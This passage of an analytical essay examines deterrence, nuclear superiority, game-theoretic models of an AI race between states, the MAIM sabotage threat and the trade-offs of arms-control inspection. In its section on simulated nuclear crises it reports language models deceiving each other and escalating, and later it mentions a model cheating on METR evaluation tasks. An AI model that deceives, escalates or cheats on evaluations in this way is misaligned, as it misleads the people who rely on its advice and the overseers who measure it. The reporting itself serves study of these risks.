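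The comparison resembles a natural experiment because the other factors in their data were almost identical in the two years, but it cannot separate the effect of Japan's capability from that of its resolve. Japan had begun a full-scale war with China in between, which tied down its troops and gave Moscow reason to think it would not risk a second war. Soviet leaders could therefore have taken the smaller force at Changkufeng as a sign of weaker resolve as well as lower capability.

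In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western half of Berlin but did not attack the aircraft supplying it. It had ten times as many troops ready for immediate action as the Western side, and about three times as many counting standing forces and reserves. Signorino and Tarar's model predicts that deterrence would succeed, but that without nuclear weapons the United States would almost certainly have given up Berlin. In the model, deterring the Soviet Union without them would have required slightly more forces on the spot than the Soviet Union had, or about one and a half times its total standing forces. A smaller increase would at first have made war more likely.

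Historians have reason to doubt such a neat answer. The B-29 bombers that the United States sent to Europe during the crisis were not equipped to carry nuclear weapons, and its threats were vague. The prediction also depends on a small data set. Signorino and Tarar estimate 21 coefficients from 58 crises, so their model's success in matching 93 per cent of the outcomes is not very surprising.

The data also have a selection problem, as do the arms-race studies that start from disputes. They leave out threats that a large force deterred altogether, and cases where a surplus led a rival to arm quietly for ten years. The results are therefore better evidence of what helps once an attacker has made a threat than of how much a state should build beforehand. One finding may be a sign of provocation. Attackers were more willing to fight when the defender and its ally had more long-term potential,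 measured partly by industry and population. Signorino and Tarar suggest a preventive motive, but they warn that selection could also explain the finding.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Two nuclear-armed states provide a more direct test of surplus capability. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) argues that a larger arsenal matters even when each state could destroy the other's main cities after being attacked. He reasons that if one state has 5,000 warheads and the other 500, both would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but the state with fewer would suffer more, so the other can accept greater risks in a crisis.

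Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, which involved 26 pairs of opponents. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 pairs (54 per cent) and failed in the other 12. The state with fewer warheads achieved its basic goals in 4 pairs (15 per cent). The difference is large, but the pairs are not independent because several come from the same crisis.

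In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up. States with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are a poor way to take territory and that using them in most disputes would harm the attacker too much for the threat to be believable.

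The two studies reach different results partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann study compellence, while Kroenig includes crises in which the stronger state was defending what it had. A large arsenal could help a state keep its possessions without helping it take anyone else's. Selection can also distort both results, because a nuclear-armed state may get its way without a formal demand, or may make demands only of opponents it already knows are stubborn.

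People disagree about how much nuclear superiority mattered in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which withdrew its missiles from Cuba. Kroenig sees this as evidence that superiority mattered. But the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean, and President Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Six of his senior officials wrote in 1982 that nuclear superiority had not been decisive. Leaders can be wrong about their own reasons, but the officials' judgment makes the crisis weak evidence for building a larger arsenal.

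### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

With few real crises to study, some researchers have turned to simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players privately predicted what the other would do, then announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

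The AI models often tried to deceive each other. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had made their threats credible. Similarly, two states in Slantchev's model can both have credible threats and still fight. Under pressure, the AI models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever conceded or withdrew.

This is weak evidence about states. The models had no cities to lose and no generals or voters to answer to, and they had presumably learned about nuclear crises from text that may include much strategic theory and fiction. The game could also push them towards conflict. Every contest produced a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, whereas real crises often end in a compromise or are left unresolved. Payne finds that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. No government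 has used one in war since 1945, so the simulation differs from the historical record on nuclear use, where accuracy matters most.

The number of games is also small. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three-quarters. The reported totals imply that Claude played six games in each condition, and that GPT-5.2 played four without a deadline and eight with one. A different model or a reworded scenario might change the result. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what they know about human decisions. The simulations may be better evidence of the advice a government would get from one of these models in a crisis.

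## Deterrence between states competing for advanced AI

A state can't measure its rival's lead in AI as easily as the neighbour in the island dispute could photograph and count the defender's missiles. The leader here is the state with the greater AI capability, and the follower is the other. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, usually with the United States as the leader. Each already has enough nuclear weapons to make invading it suicidal, so a large lead in AI would mostly be surplus capability, and the follower would have to decide whether it could tolerate that lead.

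### A surplus that is hard to see and hard to give up

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of important tasks. One paper, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military uses share the same chips and often the same models, and both the economy and the armed forces are coming to depend on them. In Jervis's table, AI would belong in the row where rivals can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show whether the machines inside are answering customers' questions or designing weapons. In another of the papers, Miles Brundage doubts that outwardly visible signs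 alone could settle the question.

A government can reduce its missile arsenal by destroying missiles while inspectors watch, but to give up a lead in AI, it might have to give up chips that its banks and hospitals also use. Deleting a model would achieve little, because the developer would still have the chips, data and staff to train another, and somebody might have kept a copy.

The government also cannot control what its companies say about the technology. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, advises a leading state not to oversell the military promise of AGI to a nervous rival, but notes that firms have strong reasons to oversell it because doing so attracts investment. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written publicly that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military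 superiority", perhaps leading to an "eternal 1991". Such a statement could alarm officials in Beijing.

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would be easier to identify than AI in general. It would need the largest data centres, and the economy would not yet depend on it. But companies that serve ordinary customers already own some of the largest data centres, so observers can learn little about a data centre's purpose from its size alone. Katzke and Futerman also concede that such a project would be harder to spot if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

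The faster AI progresses, the more a lead of a given length matters. If capability doubles once a year, a state that is six months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its follower's. If AI systems take over most AI research and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable. As with preventive war, a sudden shift is much harder to bargain over than a gradual one. A paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), warns that a gap of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage and lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

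Others expect less dramatic shifts in power. Vaynman and Volpe think the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judge from earlier general-purpose technologies that a state is unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. Experts also disagree about whether speed is bad for stability. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which each side has to guess the other's capabilities, and she suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks rushing is dangerous because it leads firms and governments to cut corners. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave less time to correct mistakes about a rival's capabilities.

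Even people who can test a model directly may struggle to say how capable it is. METR, a research organization, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. A state that is behind might see no cause for alarm or think it had already lost, depending on which figure it trusted.

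### Could AI disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

How much the follower should worry depends on what the leader could do with its lead. The worst case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could provide such an advantage only if it both improved military capability too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene and undermined their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

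AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, interfere with the orders to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Fearon, in his paper for the Kreps collection, doubts that this would make a first strike safe. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If a state hides 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. Even at 99.9 per cent, the attacker runs nearly a one-in-ten risk of losing a city. The chances may not be independent, since one flaw in a communications system might prevent the whole force from firing. But the attacker would have to be sure that the flaw was real and that the victim had no backup.

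The victim can also adapt. Fearon suggests using decoys, separating control systems more strictly from outside networks, and making random choices that no computer could predict. If missile defences improved, a state could deliver its weapons some other way. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. Another political scientist, Andrew Lim, pointed out to Fearon that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

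Such changes to nuclear forces may take too long, because AI might find new weaknesses faster than states can fix them. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first of America's new missile submarines began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. They would rather have a wide variety of ways to retaliate, though they admit that this could start a destabilizing arms race. The attacker faces delays too, because even a brilliant plan for finding submarines requires sensors, factories and trained crews.

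Fearon's argument is convincing about a deliberate attack in peacetime, when a government would want to be nearly certain before taking such a risk. It is less reassuring about a crisis, because he accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike and that each side might then fear that the other is tempted to go first. Each would then attack on weaker suspicion, as in the earlier calculation about surprise attack.

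Nuclear weapons also limit what a surplus can achieve. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk, so the side with greater resolve can outbid a stronger rival. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and an AI boom in the United States would not change that. He allows that AI might help a state take territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed rival, or attack a state without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

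Being first to develop advanced AI may not give a state a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A follower can copy or steal much of what the leader has learned, which may take fewer resources than discovering it. If progress became too fast for followers to catch up this way, the leader would be more likely to lose control of its own systems, which would leave it with no advantage to use.

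The follower's leaders may not be persuaded by any of this. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what they believe about AGI than on how close anyone is to building it. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, asks whether it is better for government advisers to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, which could give them a reason to attack, or to say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

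### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons to avoid one. These assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.

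If both are true, a race is likely to frighten rivals into intervening. If the leading state avoids a war, it may still lose control of its system. A decisive advantage requires extremely rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system, and by assumption the system would be stronger than any army. Even if the system stays under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

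Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader might conceal its progress, which would be difficult with a project of that size. Or the rivals might hold back because they expect to win themselves, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security can stop rivals from keeping pace by stealing the leader's work, but it also gives them more reason to attack.

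The paper models the choice as a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. With A's payoff first in each cell (the paper prints them in the opposite order), the numbers are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

By the same calculation as in the earlier stag hunt, A should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that B will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even very imperfect monitoring could make restraint possible.

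That conclusion depends on how bad it is to race alone. Suppose disaster is worth 0 to A, and winning safely is worth the same as mutual restraint, 10. Racing alone is then worth 2 only if it ends in disaster four times out of five. A more confident government would reach a different answer:

| Chance that racing alone ends in disaster | Value of winning safely | Value of racing alone | Trust that A needs to hold back |
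|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 11% |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 12 | 10.8 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The argument against racing fails once a government is even moderately confident in its engineers and even slightly prefers victory to a draw.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of the same difficulty. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so it races. To prefer restraint, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back, even though it values winning only as protection. Katzke and Futerman reply that a non-negligible chance of disaster is enough for both states to prefer a world in which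 neither builds it. Each state would still need far more trust in the other than the 11 per cent in their table.

A president who expected to control the system might also see greater domestic power as a benefit rather than a danger, much like the faction in Powell's model that fights because victory would keep it in office.

Other writers have used different games. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after the game in which trusting the other side does not help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin with the prisoner's dilemma, valuing racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 2 and holding back alone at 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage. With these changes, they say, racing is no longer the dominant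 strategy.

But with those payoffs, holding back is no better for a state than racing if its rival holds back, and worse if its rival races. The state should therefore race unless it is completely certain of its rival's restraint. They warn against putting much weight on the numbers, but the ranking of the payoffs alone causes this problem. Their argument is stronger if cooperation has benefits of its own, as they believe it does. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, a state would hold back once it was more than 50 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

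A state that acts on its estimate of a rival can also change the rival's behaviour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research from 2025 that found little public evidence that China was racing towards AGI. If the United States raced because it assumed that China was racing, it might prompt China to do so.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

A threat might restrain states that don't trust each other enough to hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a threat of this kind, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it either doesn't try or moves slowly enough for them to tolerate. *Seeking stability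 in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the sabotage as preventive, since it comes before the superintelligence exists.

This is mainly deterrence by denial, because the attack is meant to make the project fail. The risk of a wider war, which both sides face, adds an element of punishment. Suppose the leader would gain 10 from sole control of superintelligence, the follower would lose 10, and the leader has to spend 2 on the attempt. An attack has a probability e of stopping the project and a probability w of starting a war in which each side loses 50. The follower is willing to attack if 10e > 50w. A leader that expects an attack gives up the attempt if 10(1 − e) − 2 < 50w.

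| Chance that the attack stops the project | The threat deters the leader if the chance of war is | The follower is willing to attack if the chance of war is |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | above 10% | below 6% |
| 50% | above 6% | below 10% |
| 80% | above 0 | below 16% |

In the first row, the threat fails whatever the chance of war, because either the leader carries on despite it or the follower doesn't dare to carry it out. In the second row, deterrence works only when the chance of war is between 6 and 10 per cent, and no government can judge that chance so precisely. The range is much wider when the attack is likely to succeed. As in Schram's model, a greater danger of escalation gives the leader more reason to stop but makes the follower less willing to carry out the threat.

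The example assumes that the follower notices the attempt in time. When the attack has a 50 per cent chance of success and an 8 per cent chance of starting a war, the leader gives up only if it thinks the follower is at least 89 per cent likely to notice. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and American companies to have trouble keeping secrets. Progress over months or years would also give China time to react. But influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so they might follow every development and still misjudge its importance.

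Dangerous AI projects may also become harder to detect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to reduce the computing power such a project needs, until it no longer needs a large data centre. They therefore think MAIM could slow AI for a while but probably couldn't stop it permanently. If the leader hid its work, the follower might also attack a harmless site by mistake.

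The leader needs to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but no single step turns an ordinary AI project into a bid for dominance. One proposed limit is the point at which AI systems improve themselves, but that point may be hard to identify because the systems can take over AI research gradually. The leader could expand its data centres and training runs a little at a time, without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. A numerical limit might not help either. If the follower had threatened to act against any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, one of METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been above the limit and the other below it.

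Delaney sets out several replies to critics of MAIM, drawing on a response by Hendrycks and Khoja and on other work. One is that a vague limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. Another is that the follower could begin with mild sabotage, which would show the leader where the limit lay and leave time to negotiate. That works only if the leader knows who was responsible. Mueller points out that small attacks are easier to conceal, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. But a follower that conceals an attack to avoid retaliation can't also use it to warn the leader.

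### Would the follower carry out the threat?

Delaney divides the prediction that MAIM will constrain American AI into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent). The second is that China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements. Raising each by 10 percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 would give 15 per cent.

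The second claim is uncertain largely because China has alternatives. It might expect to steal or copy American models and stay close enough to prevent a decisive American advantage. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if China expected to put the technology to better use. Espionage would then be more useful than sabotage, and an attack could be counterproductive. Russia, which has less hope of competing in AI, may have more reason to attack.

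The leader may not be able to deter the follower from attacking its AI by threatening to damage the follower's AI in return. Mueller observes that the side losing the race might gladly accept that exchange, since it would lose a less valuable system than the leader would. A threat of heavier retaliation would be more frightening but less credible, especially after a minor attack.

The United States might try to remove the motive by promising never to use superintelligence against China's government. Delaney doubts that such a promise could bind the United States once it no longer feared anyone's response. This is an extreme case of the commitment problem, because China might never be able to reverse the American advantage.

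Deterrence also requires China to give assurances about its own projects. If China sabotages American projects while continuing its own, the United States has little reason to stop. Slowing down would leave the United States almost as likely to suffer harm as before, so r − s would be small in the earlier condition (r − s)H > x. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American restraint. If both sides accepted limits, they would need a way to verify them.

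Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that security measures could make MAIM more dangerous. As projects become better protected against covert sabotage, open military attack may be the only threat left, which could make war more likely. Deterrence also works only if the leader believes the threat, and some government officials may not know about it. They don't reject deterrence, because it could give safety research more time and an uncontrolled race would also risk nuclear war. They can't say which risk is greater, and they prefer cooperation to either deterrence or an uncontrolled race.

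### An attack by the leader

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways a race to AGI might lead to preventive war. They conclude that war is unlikely overall, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Most other writers in this debate assume that the state that is behind would attack first. The later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same findings.

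The preventive-war models suggest one reason this might be so. A follower that attacks before AGI exists has to act on a forecast, against a leader that can still retaliate in full. Once the leader has AGI, it knows what it would lose if others caught up, so it becomes the state that expects to decline. It may also expect AGI to make a war less destructive for itself. If AGI cut the expected destruction from a half to a quarter of what is at stake, the destruction would fall below Powell's one-third threshold for a shift of 0.5, and war would become attractive.

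Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation applies here too. If the follower could still destroy several of the leader's cities, expected destruction would stay high and the leader would have good reason to leave it alone. The danger would be greater if the leader wrongly believed that AGI had made it safe, or if the follower had no nuclear weapons.

### Protection that threatens nobody

Some measures can protect a state's AI without adding to its ability to attack. Mueller recommends spare capacity, fewer single points of failure, and better ways to identify who is behind a covert attack. These resemble the defender's spending on hiding or hardening its first batch of missiles. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a broader policy around such measures in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI sector more resilient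 and to prepare for rapid advances in its adversaries' military AI. They aim to avoid strategic disaster however the race turns out, without depending on winning it or slowing it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects mutual threats of attack, in favour of restraint, assurance and resilience.

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, however, because a project that can survive sabotage is harder to deter. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American victory might want AI projects to stay visible and within a rival's reach, while someone who prefers an American victory would want them hardened. Mueller accepts that a state can't maximize its protection and also reassure its rival by remaining vulnerable. The United States may have little choice, because its AI sector is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, which would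 make it difficult to leave deliberately exposed. But those companies may resist paying for protection if they don't believe anyone will attack them.

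## Why inspection can make a state less safe

A state can make its data centres harder to attack by hiding or hardening them, but this also makes it harder for a rival to check what the state is doing there. An agreement to limit AI would require the state to allow inspections, and what the inspectors see might help a rival attack the data centres.

Suppose the defender and its neighbour in the island dispute have 300 missiles each and agree to stop there. An attacker needs at least 1.5 times as many missiles as its target, so neither can attack. The neighbour's inspectors then visit the defender's bases to count the missiles, and learn where each one is. If this would let the neighbour's aircraft destroy 40 per cent of them at the start of a war, the defender would have only 180 left against the neighbour's 300, and the neighbour could attack. The defender would need more than 333 missiles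 to be safe, up from more than 200 before the inspection. That is the same increase it would need if the neighbour had added 200 missiles, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of everything it produced. Like war, arming is wasteful, because states could negotiate the same result and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but this doesn't explain why states so often refuse the inspections that can dispel that fear.

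### A model of inspection

In the model, one state might arm and the other wants to stop it. At the start of each period, the second state either takes costly action or proposes how to divide what the two are disputing. The action could be a war, an air strike, sanctions or a build-up of its own, and any of these ends the game. If the second state makes an offer, the first decides whether to allow inspection and whether to accept the offer. Refusing it also leads to conflict.

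A state that accepts can still secretly try to develop a new weapon. Each attempt has a cost and a small chance of success. Success is obvious at once, because a state with a new weapon wants its rival to know. The inspecting state detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the other state is open to inspection, and there are no false alarms.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the conditions for an agreement. Suppose each period of peace is worth 1 to the two states together, and each values the next period at 90 per cent of this one, so lasting peace is worth 10. Without an agreement, the inspecting state starts an arms race that leaves it with 6.5 and the other with 3, wasting 0.5. An attempt to develop the weapon uses up 0.15 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A state that has the weapon can secure 8.

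An agreement has to make cheating unattractive. A secret attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3) − 0.15, or 0.30, to the state under inspection. The most the agreement can offer that state for complying is the 0.5 that an arms race would waste, which is worth 0.45 when discounted by one period. The state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and the other side detects it, which happens to a failed attempt with probability τ. The state therefore complies if 0.45(0.1 + 0.9τ) is at least 0.30, which requires τ to be at least 63 per cent. If spies and satellites can detect that share of failed attempts, the two states don't need inspectors. This example assumes that they detect only 20 per cent.

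The inspecting state also has to prefer the agreement to exploiting what it learns. Let g be the amount by which inspections improve its payoff from a conflict. That state could wait one period and then start an arms race or a war with its new information, which is worth 0.9(6.5 + g) today. The other state could expel the inspectors and try for the weapon, which is worth 0.9(0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3) − 0.15, or 3. With the 1 that the states share in the meantime, these add up to 9.85 + 0.9g. Peace is worth 10 to the two states together, so if g is above about 0.17, it cannot give both of them as much as they would get by breaking the agreement.

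Inspections must therefore detect enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat, without letting the inspectors learn too much else about the inspected state. If the least detection that would deter cheating is more than the inspected state can safely allow, no level of inspection satisfies both states. The next table assumes that the inspected state loses whatever the inspecting state gains.

| Rise in g for every 10 points of detection above 20% | Minimum detection | Maximum detection | Agreement |
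|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% | Possible |
| 0.02 | 65% | 100% | Possible |
| 0.035 | 67% | 68% | Barely possible |
| 0.05 | 68% | 53% | Impossible |

The minimum rises slightly because an inspecting state that would do better in a conflict concedes less in peacetime, which makes the weapon more tempting to the other side. When inspectors learn nothing else of military value, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. The limit on g is tight in this example because an arms race would waste so little. If the inspecting state's only alternative were a ruinous war, it would have less use for its inspectors' discoveries. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm.

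### Palaces, empty cupboards and missile plants

Iraq is their clearest case of a state that refused inspection for reasons other than hiding weapons. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 war, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only very intrusive inspections could have shown whether Iraq had disarmed. But the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

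Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could also learn how to get past his guards. His palaces posed a similar problem because he lived in them and they were big enough to hide weapons work. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. He also feared what inspectors would reveal to Iran.

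Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without this problem. That is harder to accept, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. A clean inspection report might therefore not have reassured Washington for long.

Inspection can weaken deterrence by exposing a state's military shortages. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so states could check the limits through spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military production, so limits on air forces required inspectors. The Allies had already inspected defeated Germany, and Britain and France both thought the inspections worked, but Britain would not accept them at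 home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that France would then stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify limits on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. American officials later concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets. The treaty the two sides signed in 1987 used narrower checks. The United States had devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and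 Benz, 2026) describes equipment that used neutron measurements to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Politics also helped, because Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

These cases are good evidence that fear of disclosure can block an agreement, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending better inspections would have saved. Officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can also cite the risk of spying as an excuse.

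### Two kinds of dual use

How much inspectors learn by accident depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Inspectors have to look closely if distinguishability is low, and they see a lot that is unrelated to the treaty if integration is high.

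| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspectors stay away or see only part: warships, armoured vehicles |
| Hard to tell apart | Close inspection is acceptable: production of nuclear fuel | The "dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970 |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States usually accept this because the plant reveals little about their military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they saw that inspections could also assure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack, which was worth some industrial espionage.

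A technology can also move into the dead zone. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs, and American officials were confident they could spot a weapon in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not provide for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it, and armed forces and companies were coming to depend on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet side wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

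The two papers explain the missile limits of the 1970s differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the superpowers having moved their missiles into silos, where nobody could confuse them with space rockets. For AI, the first explanation is a reason to invest in better sensors, and the second is a reason to physically separate permitted and prohibited work.

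### Where the parts of AI belong

Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as a single technology and put it in the dead zone. Their data set excludes components such as microprocessors, so the table below extends their scheme to parts of AI they did not rate separately. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| | Telling military from civilian use | Integration |
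|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Hard, because the same chip can do both | High |
| Data centres | Large ones are easy to find, but their uses are hard to tell apart | High, though lower if the owner keeps military work elsewhere |
| Model weights | Very hard, because the same file can serve both | High, if hospitals and intelligence agencies use the same model |
| Military applications | Mixed: an armed drone is easier to recognize than targeting software | High within the armed forces |

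Unlike counting missiles, inspecting model weights could give the inspecting state the capability that the treaty limits, because an inspector who copies the weights has the model. The copy would also give that state information about how to attack the model.

The first scale matters less under some limits. A cap on all large training runs would apply equally to armies and companies, so inspectors would only have to tell permitted computing from prohibited computing. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles in the interwar years, which would have been easy to verify but might have done too much harm to the civilian economy. A cap on only the largest training runs would do less economic harm, but smaller runs would escape it.

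Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting behaviour instead of capability when a technology is in the dead zone. Inspectors would not need to see inside anyone's models, but other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

### What AI inspectors would check, and what they would learn

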